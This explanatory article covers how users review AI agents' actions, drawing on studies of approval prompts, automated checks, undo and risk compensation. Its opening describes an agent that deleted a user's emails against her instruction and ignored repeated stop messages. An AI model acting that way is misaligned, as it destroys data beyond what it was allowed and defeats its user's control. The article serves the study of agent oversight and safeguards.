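# Designing AI agent safeguards that resist user complacency and offsetting

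## What are complacency and offsetting?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks, such as editing files, sending email or making payments. Some of its actions do harm, so developers add safeguards, which are features that prevent harmful actions or repair the damage afterwards. A safeguard can work as designed and still protect people less than its engineers predicted, because people behave differently once they have it. They may check the agent less than they should (complacency) or give it riskier work because they feel protected (offsetting). Psychologists and economists were studying both effects in control rooms, cockpits and cars decades before AI agents existed, and much of the evidence still comes from their work.

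In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, was using OpenClaw, an agent that ran on a Mac mini in her home. According to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces, she asked it to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and told it to do nothing until she said so. It started deleting anyway. Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm she sent it four messages, the last of them "STOP OPENCLAW", but it carried on until she ran to the computer. How much she lost is unclear. Goldman (2026) wrote in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that it deleted her entire inbox, while the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) refers to hundreds of emails.

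Yue explained that the same arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the agent's software condenses the earlier conversation to make room for more, and her instruction was lost. That instruction, held in the agent's working memory, had been her only protection, and nothing outside the agent enforced it. She called this a "rookie mistake". The weeks of good behaviour were real evidence, but only about a small inbox that hardly mattered. She may have become less watchful, or she may have handed over the real inbox because she trusted the instruction to hold. Her posts do not show which, and the two call for different remedies.

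Most agent products offer safeguards stronger than an instruction. An approval prompt asks the user to allow or refuse an action before the agent takes it. Undo reverses an action afterwards, often by restoring a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of an earlier state. A sandbox confines the agent to an isolated part of the computer so that its mistakes stay there. An automated check is a program, sometimes a second AI model, that inspects a proposed action and blocks it if it looks harmful. All of these safeguards leave residual risk, which is the harm that can still happen when a safeguard works as designed. For example, undo can restore a deleted file, but it cannot unsend an email that somebody has read.

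### Complacency and habituation

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its actual failure rate warrants, because it usually works. Light checking is often sensible. If an agent renames files and bad names are rare and easy to fix, a user who checks one in fifty saves time at little risk. Checking so few becomes complacency when the agent fails more often than this allows for.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed experiments on complacency and found that it appears when people have several things to do at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not overcome it. This is a problem for AI agents because people mostly delegate to an agent so they can do something else, which then competes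 with the agent for their attention.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why even a well-intentioned human supervisor starts from a weak position. It discusses process plants and flight decks, where automatic controls handled normal running and a person stood by for trouble. Designers automate because they regard operators as unreliable, yet they leave operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate. When trouble comes, the operator is out of practice, because control skills and rarely recalled knowledge deteriorate without use. The operator also lacks a current picture of the plant. People who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone answering an alarm has no such preparation.

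Asking operators to watch more closely does not solve this. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Requiring a written log does not help much either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The plant's owners also installed the automatic controls because the controls do the job better than the operator, yet they expect the operator to judge whether the controls are doing it properly. No amount of effort removes that difficulty. Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the largest investment in operator training.

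She argues from industrial practice and other people's experiments. The half-hour limit may apply less well to AI agents because it concerns continuous watching, whereas someone using an agent often answers separate requests. The loss of skill and context looks more directly relevant. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply the irony to agents. They cite research in which experienced developers trusted an agent to do what its plan said and assumed that code was correct once it had passed its tests. Their paper is a position paper, and they describe the evidence on agents as still emerging.

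Habituation can look like complacency, but it is a different process. It is the decline in response to a prompt or warning after repeated exposure, and it does not require trust in the system behind the prompt. A user who deeply distrusts an agent may still click through its fortieth identical request of the morning. With approval prompts, the result is approval fatigue, the tendency to approve without reading after many prompts. The difference would show if an agent suddenly began to fail more often, and visibly. Its users would have good reason to become less complacent, but if it still asked permission for every trivial step, the prompts would be no easier to read carefully. Either process lowers the catch rate, the share of harmful actions that a reviewer refuses, which researchers have begun to measure for agents.

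### Offsetting and the offset fraction

Offsetting means taking more risk because a safeguard is present, which cancels some or all of the safeguard's benefit. Traffic researchers call it risk compensation. In a 2000 lecture to injury prevention specialists, James Hedlund described it as the theory that people "use up" the additional safety through riskier actions. Unlike complacency, offsetting need not involve a mistake. A user who lets an agent reorganise a large folder because they know undo works well may have judged the risk correctly.

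A simple ratio expresses how much of a safeguard's benefit disappears:

**offset fraction = (actual loss − predicted loss) ÷ (loss before − predicted loss)**

The predicted loss is what an engineer would expect if nobody changed their behaviour. Suppose a user delegates 100 risky actions a month, 1% of them fail, and each failure costs $1,000. The expected loss is $1,000 a month. The developer then adds an undo feature that recovers 60% of the cost of each failure, so the predicted loss falls to $400. But the user feels safer and now delegates 175 risky actions a month. The actual loss is 175 × 1% × $400, or $700. The user therefore loses $300 of the predicted $600 saving, an offset fraction of one half. At 250 actions the loss is back to $1,000, and at 300 it is $1,200, more than before the undo feature was added. The extra delegation may have value of its own, so a user whose losses have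 not fallen may still be better off.

More generally, if a safeguard removes a share *r* of the loss and the user multiplies the number of risky actions by *m*, the offset fraction is (*m* − 1)(1 − *r*) ÷ *r*. This reaches one, meaning the benefit is gone, when *m* equals 1 ÷ (1 − *r*). A safeguard that removes 20% of the loss loses its whole benefit if the user delegates 25% more risky actions, while one that removes 90% loses it only if the user delegates ten times as many. The worst case is a weak safeguard that users think is strong, because they may then delegate enough to cancel its benefit.

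This calculation has two limitations when applied to agents. First, it assumes that undo works as well on the new actions as on the old ones. If the 75 additional actions are all irreversible emails or payments, their failures cost the full $1,000 each, the monthly loss rises to $1,150, and the offset fraction rises from 0.5 to 1.25. Second, the fraction measures lost benefit without identifying its cause. A user who still delegates 100 actions but has stopped reading the prompts, so that 1.75% of the actions now fail, also loses $700. Determining whether the problem is offsetting, complacency or habituation therefore requires data on users' behavior as well as their losses.

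### How large offsetting has been

The claim that offsetting can be complete goes back to the economist Sam Peltzman, who studied the safety equipment that US regulators required in cars from the 1960s, such as seat belts and padded instrument panels. In his model, as described in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006), drivers trade the risk of death against "driving intensity", meaning speed, thrills and recklessness. Safety equipment lowers the risk at any given intensity, so people drive more intensely. The model doesn't specify how much more, so Peltzman estimated this from US accident data for 1947 to 1972. He concluded that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023), which amounts to an offset fraction of about one. He also found that some of the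 deaths had shifted from drivers to pedestrians. The summary of Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, makes the milder claim that the evidence is broadly consistent with "some increase" in risk-taking.

The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further and predicted full compensation. In his risk homeostasis theory, each person has a target level of risk and continually compares it with the risk they feel. If the road feels safer than the target, they drive less carefully until the gap closes, much as a thermostat brings a room back to its set temperature. Only measures that change the target can then have a lasting effect. The standard example is Sweden's switch from driving on the left to the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries fell sharply at first, then returned to their earlier level within about a year as drivers got used to the change. This is decent evidence that people respond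 to danger they can feel, an idea street designers later used in "shared space". It is weaker evidence for Wilde's theory, because the switch made the roads feel more dangerous for a while and gave drivers no new protection to offset. Vrolix reports that critics also object that Wilde never explained in detail how people set their target or how anyone could measure it.

Peltzman's statistics soon drew objections. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, contrasted them with several studies in which seat belts and federal standards had substantially reduced deaths among car occupants. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reconstructed his time-series equations and found them too unstable for prediction, although his conclusions rested partly on their predictions. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer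 Behavior*, re-estimated the model with richer data and found little or no offsetting. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, did find some, but it was much smaller than the engineering benefit of the equipment.

Seat belt laws provide a better test, because a belt protects the driver but not pedestrians. If deaths rise among people outside the car after a law takes effect, drivers may be taking more risks. Vrolix collects several such studies. Great Britain's law took effect in January 1983, and Harvey and Durbin estimated that casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, while deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists. They noted that other factors could have contributed. Evans and Graham, using data from all 50 US states for 1975 to 1987, found that belt laws cut deaths among car occupants by about 8%. In states where police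 could enforce the law only after stopping a car for something else, deaths rose by 8.7% among pedestrians and 14.3% among cyclists. These groups are much smaller than car occupants, so the increases do not imply that the laws saved no lives overall, and Evans and Graham rejected the theory of full compensation. But the increases suggest that the laws harmed some people they did not protect. The loss in an offset fraction should therefore include losses to other people, such as a colleague whose files an agent overwrites.

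Some results are closer to Peltzman's. Garbacz later studied New Zealand from 1960 to 1985 and estimated that the benefit of belt use for all road users was about half the benefit for car occupants alone. Calkins and Zlatoper compared 48 US states and found that belt laws were associated with more total road deaths in 1988 and, less clearly, in 1997. But comparing states in a single year provides weak evidence, because states with dangerous roads may be more likely to pass such laws. Together, the driving studies fit partial offsetting better than full compensation, but they disagree considerably about how much is offset.

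Bicycle helmets may lead to almost no offsetting. In *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour*, Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues (2019) reviewed 23 studies of whether helmet use is associated with riskier behaviour. Eighteen did not support a link, three were mixed, and two, both from the same laboratory, supported one. In ten of the studies, people with helmets behaved more safely. *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention*, a later review of meta-analyses, reports that adjusting for a hypothetical compensation effect barely changed the estimated protection.

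The count of 18 to 2 is less decisive than it looks, because most of the studies compared people who wear helmets with people who do not, and cautious people may be more likely to buy one. Only three studies followed the same cyclists with and without a helmet. In one of those, regular wearers rode more slowly when they took the helmet off. The reviewers do not accept this as evidence of offsetting, because they say that becoming more careful after removing a helmet is not the same as becoming less careful after putting one on. That is a strict reading, and the researchers who ran the experiment disagreed with it. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* also cites a study in which men, but not women, rode faster with a helmet on.

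The two supportive studies both have problems. In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016), participants wore an eye tracker mounted on either a helmet or a baseball cap, and those with the helmet took more risks in a laboratory task. The helmet could not have protected them in that task, so they were not offsetting any real gain in safety. If the result is right, it concerns the mere suggestion of safety. The other study, from 2007, found that drivers passed closer to a cyclist who was wearing a helmet. Olivier and Walter re-analysed its data in *Bicycle Helmet Wearing Is Not Associated with Close Motor Vehicle Passing*, and the effect disappeared when they counted only whether drivers came within a metre.

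### When people offset, and what might stop them

Why would offsetting be noticeable with some safeguards and close to zero with others? Hedlund proposed four conditions, which Vrolix summarises. People have to notice the measure. It has to affect them, either by changing how the task goes or by making them feel safer. They need a motive to behave differently, and they need enough freedom to do so. If any one of these is missing, Hedlund expected no compensation. A helmet arguably fails on motive, since most cyclists are already riding about as fast as they care to pedal. (That is a guess, but it would fit the findings.)

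Feedback also seems to matter. Vrolix reports several analyses in which drivers compensated more for antilock brakes than for airbags. Drivers feel better brakes every time they slow down, while an airbag does nothing until a crash. Like an airbag, undo helps only after something has gone wrong, but a user who restores a file every few days regularly sees that it works, as a driver does with brakes. Undo also fits Hedlund's other conditions fairly well, since delegating more saves time and usually nothing stops the user from doing so. This analogy with cars gives grounds to expect some offsetting with agents, but it doesn't show how much.

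The conditions are useful mainly because they show where a designer could intervene. The table lists the main countermeasures and what each is meant to change.

| Countermeasure | Acts on | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Plain disclosure of what undo cannot reverse | Feeling safer (offsetting) | Users' sense of protection moves closer to the protection they have |
| Removing reassurance cues, the icons and messages that tell users they are protected | Noticing (offsetting) | The safeguard still works, but users think about it less |
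| Friction, meaning deliberately added time or effort, that rises with the stakes | Motive (offsetting); habituation | Risky delegation saves less time, and trivial actions no longer produce prompts |
| Attention checks, including planted test cases (known bad items among real ones) | Complacency; habituation | Reviewers have a reason to read each item |
| Active participation in consequential steps | Complacency | Users keep their skills and their picture of the task |
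| Hard stops, which the user cannot dismiss with a click | Freedom to act (offsetting) | The risky action does not go ahead, however safe the user feels |

A measure aimed at one process can make another worse. A developer may add approval prompts to counter complacency, but the extra prompts speed up habituation. Removing a reassuring icon might discourage offsetting, but it also takes information away from users who would have checked what the icon covered before giving the agent access to a real inbox.

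## How carefully do people review AI agents' actions?

To measure a catch rate, researchers have to know which actions are harmful, and nobody has a reliable list for everyday use. They can get around this by planting harmful actions as tests. In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported a large experiment of this kind on Claude Code, its agent for programmers. By default, Claude Code had asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic was about to replace those prompts on several plans with "auto mode", in which an automated check decides instead, and it published the experiment as part of its case for the change.

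### The 1,053-tester experiment

For a coding study described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor to work in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

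Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused 6 that the check had let through, so adding human review to the check would have increased the total very little, to 943, or 89.6%.

The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Habituation would produce this pattern, but so would tiredness or a wish to finish. Anthropic does not report whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point in the session. If it did not, some of the drop may reflect differences between the testers who reached 50 prompts and those who did not.

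The human figure of 13.6% is a poor estimate of how carefully developers would guard their own databases. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a bad command could not harm their work, and some may have assumed that a test environment was safe to damage. But knowing they were being evaluated should have made them more careful. It's unclear how much they knew about programming, since they are described as professional testers in Anthropic's text but as developers in the chart caption quoted by Willison (2026) in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic was also arguing for a product change. It does not report how many safe commands the testers or the check refused, which matters because a reviewer can catch every harmful command by refusing everything. Still, the gap between people and the check was 75 percentage points, and these flaws would have to be very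 large to explain it.

People do much better when they expect danger. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed more than 40,000 plays of a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. Across 409,000 decisions, the average player caught about two threats in three. But about 34% of the commands were threats, far more than developers meet at work, and the players knew the game was testing them. Even so, they approved `npm run analyze` 65% of the time. This command runs a script stored in the project, and a log just above the prompt showed that the script sent data to an outside server.

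Players' vigilance also led them to block safe commands, including a routine command for clearing old build files, which they blocked 45% of the time. Only 21% of players caught every threat while blocking no more than one in five of the safe commands. The game and the experiment used different commands and different people, so no single factor explains the gap between their catch rates, but the share of commands that were threats probably contributed.

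### Approval rates in ordinary use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave 93%. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic acknowledges that most permission prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but thinks an approval rate this high suggests that many users click through by reflex.

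An approval rate alone does not show how carefully people review an agent's actions. Suppose that one command in 1,000 is harmful. A perfect reviewer with no other objections would approve 99.9% of commands. Two users who each refuse 30 commands in 1,000 have the same approval rate, 97%, even if one reviews far better than the other. One might refuse at random and catch 3% of the harmful commands. The other might catch all of them by refusing the harmful command and 29 more that would have wasted time.

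The plan figure shows that users are willing to say no to the agent, so politeness alone doesn't explain the low refusal rate for commands. But a user can reject a perfectly safe plan because they would prefer a different approach, while a single command in the middle of an agreed task gives them much less to disagree with. The difference between 39% and 3% may therefore reflect what users are reviewing as much as how carefully they review it.

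Users' settings are better evidence of weak review, because a standing permission covers commands the user has not yet seen. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created an allow-rule, which lets matching shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic counted 5% who allowed any shell command and another 43% who allowed everything sent to an interpreter such as Python. The second kind of rule is almost as broad, since a Python program can also delete files or send data. OpenAI also found that a "sizable minority" of users in its internal traffic had allowed every command beginning with "python".

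Many users go further and switch the permission prompts off. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. This might be sensible inside a sandbox with nothing valuable in it, but Anthropic does not say how many of the sessions ran in one. It might also be offsetting, if people bypass the prompts because they trust the sandbox or their backups too much.

An approval also doesn't necessarily express what the user wants. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they decide on permission requests. They warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may just be tired of answering. An allow-rule created in that state remains in place after the fatigue has passed.

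Some approval prompts don't give even a careful reader enough information to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, actions were approved automatically, for example because the user had turned on a mode that allows everything. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Some reports involved both problems. Approving `python3 setup.py`, for instance, authorises whatever the script contains. Because all the reports involve harm, they can't show how often review fails, but they do show that more attention would not always have helped.

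Asking people how closely they review actions avoids the ambiguity of approval rates but relies on self-reports. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. By type of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for accessing the internet and connected tools.

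Being careful in general didn't seem to help much. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, and that difference could easily be chance. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who didn't. This gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more freely. Developers who inspected the exact lines an agent had changed were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without close review.

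### Do experienced users supervise less, or differently?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) offers a more favourable reading of automatic approval, based on how people use Claude Code as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic concluded that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed, and so had not necessarily given up oversight.

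Experienced users interrupt more often, which is evidence against the simplest version of the complacency explanation. If they were just complacent, we would expect them to interrupt less, or at least no more. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the increase, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the numbers, since the rate nearly doubled from a low base.

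The interruption rate might rise without anyone becoming a better supervisor. A user who approves every step can stop the agent by refusing a prompt. Without prompts, interrupting is the main way to stop it, so some refusals would become interruptions even if the user were paying less attention than before. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that part of the shift may come from the default settings, which start everyone on manual approval. The most experienced users also probably differed from the average newcomer from the start. The analysis covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day or more.

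What users interrupt *for* seems more telling. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself sorted by reason, the most common was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Preventing harm is not among the common reasons listed, although some of the corrections may have done so. The developers in Wu and colleagues' survey gave similar answers. While 65% intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, only 34% did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. (That may partly be because agents misunderstand tasks more often than they try to destroy things.)

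The same survey found little evidence that people compensate for delegating more to agents. Developers who granted more autonomy in a given kind of work tended to approve actions without close review more often. This pattern appeared in 48 of the 77 combinations of work and action. These developers were also no more likely to use safeguards such as access limits. Because the survey collected data at only one point in time, it cannot show that delegating more made anyone less careful.

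This looks like a real change in how people supervise agents, and it may well be an improvement for keeping a task on course. Waiting to interrupt is a weaker defence against a rare harmful action, because the user has to notice the action in time and the agent has to stop. Summer Yue noticed and still had to run to her computer to stop the agent. However, only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible on Anthropic's programming interface, through which other companies build agents. The study did not measure how often experienced users catch harmful actions, so we can't tell whether they are complacent.

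### Reviewing finished work

Users also review an agent's output, usually with more time and information than a permission prompt gives them. Two laboratory studies from 2026 found that these reviewers do check the output, but often check the wrong thing and then feel sure of the result.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one with an error that made the supplied tests fail, and one with a defect that the tests missed. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions. Smart glasses recorded where participants looked, a watch recorded heart and breathing measures, and software logged what they typed and ran.

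Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They did more than run the compulsory tests in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 of those the extra step was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they failed to see what it meant.

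In one of the tasks, a reasonable check could easily miss the agent's error. The program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill, but the agent's version ignored them. Testing it with a cancelled charge would not expose the error, whereas testing it with a charge and an equal refund would leave the full charge on the bill instead of a zero balance.

The body sensors did little to distinguish good review from bad. Heart and breathing measures did not differ between defects that people fixed and defects they missed, and gaze was not a reliable indicator once the researchers compared each participant with themselves. Time was a better indicator, as participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent-defect tasks they got right and 5.8 on those they got wrong. On the tasks they got right, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing. Skill in Python made a measurable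 difference to whether participants fixed the defects, but frequent experience with agents did not.

Some results suggest that people can become more alert, at least for a while. Participants' success rate rose from 28% to 51% after they saw their first-round results, though practice may explain part of the increase. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. One correct program may have been enough to relax them, which would fit the account of complacency. However, the second group had only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the comparison suggestive. The overall catch rate also depends heavily on the defects chosen, since success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

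In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system whose agent operates a web browser and shows users a trace, or record, of its steps. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants ran several tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six attempts, the agent had estimated a youth price that it could not find, and only three participants noticed.

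In the second study, participants judged finished answers using different summaries. They did worst with a flowchart of the agent's steps, recognising 39% of the wrong answers, and best with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, when they recognised 65%. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

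The researchers then built an interface that linked a checklist of requirements and assumptions to the full trace. In the third study, each participant used both this interface and the ordinary trace, and half of the answers they saw were wrong. Participants correctly rejected wrong answers faster with the new interface, taking 230 seconds on average instead of 271. Overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%. The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either interface, and that accuracy rose only because they no longer rejected correct answers.

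When participants accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new interface than with the ordinary trace, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. The study was small, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks beside completed requirements, which were intended to help people review, also reassured them. The marks repeated the agent's own claims, so some appeared beside requirements it had wrongly reported as met.

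### The missing comparison

Low catch rates show that people review agents badly, but they don't show complacency or offsetting, which are changes in people's behaviour. To test for offsetting, researchers would have to observe the same users with and without the safeguard, and almost nobody has done this for agents. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues came close by giving the same people two interfaces, but the researchers chose the tasks for both. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) had 22 people do tasks themselves and also oversee an agent doing them. That comparison varies who does the work, so it doesn't show what a safeguard adds.

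In an experiment by Yan, described by Salerno and colleagues, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. The experiment compared three safeguards: approving each action, automated review, and policies that users wrote in advance. The policies blocked the least overreach, meaning actions beyond what the user had authorised, and people had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions at the time. These results help in choosing between safeguards, but because the day was simulated, they provide little evidence about whether the same people would hand over riskier work of their own once they felt protected.

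The 1,053-tester experiment has the same gap, because the check's 89% catch rate comes from running it on the commands that testers saw, not from observing people who knew it was there. Moving from human review to the check would reduce misses from 910 to 116. If each miss did equal damage, users would have to delegate nearly eight times as many risky actions to lose the whole benefit, provided the new actions were as easy to catch as the old. Complete offsetting therefore seems unlikely, but partial offsetting is quite possible, especially if users start delegating actions on which the check is less accurate. Anthropic says that auto mode users on its business plans complete about 25% more code submissions, but it does not say whether the additional work is riskier.

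Anthropic could have estimated an offset fraction from real use when it rolled out auto mode. In August 2026, it made auto mode the default for individual and team plans, while Enterprise customers had to opt in. The company could have compared how much each group delegated before and after that date, and how much harm followed.

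## Does telling users what cannot be undone make them more careful?

The easiest countermeasure is to tell users what undo cannot reverse. This is meant mainly for users who are less careful because they think undo covers more than it does. In one experiment, people who could see the consequences of an agent's action approved far fewer harmful requests, though they took longer. But no study appears to have isolated the effect of telling agent users what cannot be undone, and research on advertising suggests that a warning can backfire if people read it long before they act.

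### What undo has to restore

Before developers can describe undo accurately, they have to work out what it can restore. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three requirements for restoring something exactly:

- Somebody recorded the earlier state in full, in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
- Whoever is undoing the action already has the authority to write that state back, without anyone else's help.
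- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Suppose an agent makes a private document public for ten minutes. The user can make it private again, but if a stranger has read it, the third requirement fails, and restoring a backup cannot undo that.

Waghmare and Sufi use these requirements to sort actions into five reversibility classes, which assume that the action does what the agent asked for.

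| Class | What recovery involves | Example | Suggested policy for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside has changed | Reading a file | Act |
| R1, restorable | All three requirements hold | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify the user |
| R2, compensable | A known remedy gives an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Creating a database table that the user can delete | Ask, or stay within a budget the user approved earlier |
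| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changing who can open a folder | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or make up for the effect | Emailing a customer | Never act without explicit approval |

An action takes the class of its least recoverable effect, and any action the software does not recognise counts as R4. The classes do not measure severity. Permanently deleting a worthless file harms nobody, while an R2 action can do serious damage before anyone compensates for it.

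Experiments in the same paper show how undo can fail even with a good backup. In one, an agent edited a file and a colleague then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the colleague's work in all four versions of the test. A method that merged the two sets of changes removed only the agent's edit. When both edits were on the same line, that method stopped and left the file unchanged.

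Undo had similar problems in Git, the software many programmers use to record versions of a project. It worked for an ordinary commit, or saved version. But if a colleague had since added another commit, the same kind of command removed the colleague's commit from the current history and left the agent's in place. If the agent had committed in the middle of a merge, undo restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was under way.

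The third set of tests used SQLite, a common database program. An agent created a table, somebody else added a row to it, and undo then deleted the table along with the row. Afterwards the database looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a check against that starting state would have passed.

Whether an action can be undone can also depend on the software the agent is using. Reopening a closed browser tab recovered unsaved text from a simple text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. None of the three recovered unsaved text from a richer editor. Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test claims about recovery, so the results do not show how often undo fails in practice. They do show that "you can undo this" may no longer be true an hour after the agent acts.

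### How reliable are the labels?

Waghmare and Sufi, with help from AI, assigned classes to 536 tools that agents can call. Of the 203 tools that change something, they put 115 (57%) in class R4. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches. Of those ratings, 75 (51%) matched the original labels, 67 were stricter and six were more lenient.

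Nobody has established the right answers, so this is not an error rate. Some of the disagreement is about scope, such as whether an automatic notification means that an outsider has seen the change. But the original list rated 31 of the sampled tools as restorable (R1), and Sufi gave that rating to just two tools. This pattern should worry anyone who plans to show these labels to users. A false R1 is the most dangerous mistake in a disclosure, because it leads users to expect a full recovery that they may not get.

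The paper also estimates how many approval prompts the classes would produce, using 2,158 recorded agent runs. Of these, 1,209 were ordinary and 949 contained instructions planted by an attacker. Once the agent had read something, the tested version treated any action that could send data out as R4, unless the destination was on an approved list. This would have produced 1,904 approval prompts in the ordinary runs, only nine more than the 1,895 from a simple rule based on whether an action reads or writes.

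However, the simple rule would already have interrupted people a lot. Of the 770 ordinary runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a prompt under the classes. The benefit is also uncertain. In 29 successful attacks that could be traced to a particular action, the classes would have paused all 29 actions and the simple rule 18. The whole difference came from the classes treating visits to web pages as a possible way to leak data. These were recordings, so they can't show whether a user would have read the prompts or refused anything.

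### What agent products disclose

Some developers already describe the limits of undo, mostly in documentation that users may never open. For example, *Review and revert agent changes*, a guide to using agents in Microsoft's code editor Visual Studio Code, says that restoring a checkpoint brings back files and chat history but does not reverse completed terminal commands, network requests, deployments or changes to external services. For those, it directs users to Git and the recovery tools of the service concerned.

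Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code has a longer list of exclusions. Rewinding does not undo file changes made by shell commands (text instructions to the operating system) or most edits made by subagents (helpers that the main agent starts). It normally leaves out the user's own edits and those from other sessions, and it skips certain linked files. By default, Claude Code deletes a session's snapshots about 30 days after saving the last one. The list covers only files, so users have to work out for themselves that rewinding will not recall a message or repair an outside database.

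GitHub's instructions for Copilot CLI, its command-line agent, contradict themselves. According to the main text, restoring files leaves the user's later edits in place, but according to a warning box on the same page, rewinding reverts manual edits and deletes any new files. The warning is probably left over from an older design, because in June 2026 GitHub described rollback of the entire workspace. But a user can't tell from the page whether rewinding will erase their own work.

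GitHub also discloses that Copilot CLI does not capture changes to files over 10 MB, or any file changes in a turn that alters more than 500 files. The second limit means that users cannot undo an agent's changes after a huge edit, which is when they might need to most.

Even a complete list of what cannot be undone is accurate only if undo works for everything else. Cursor, another coding product, told users in its July 2025 documentation that checkpoints cover only the agent's changes and are no substitute for Git. A reply in the Cursor forum thread *Chat Checkpoints don't revert code properly* acknowledged a bug that made the chat look reverted while the files stayed modified.

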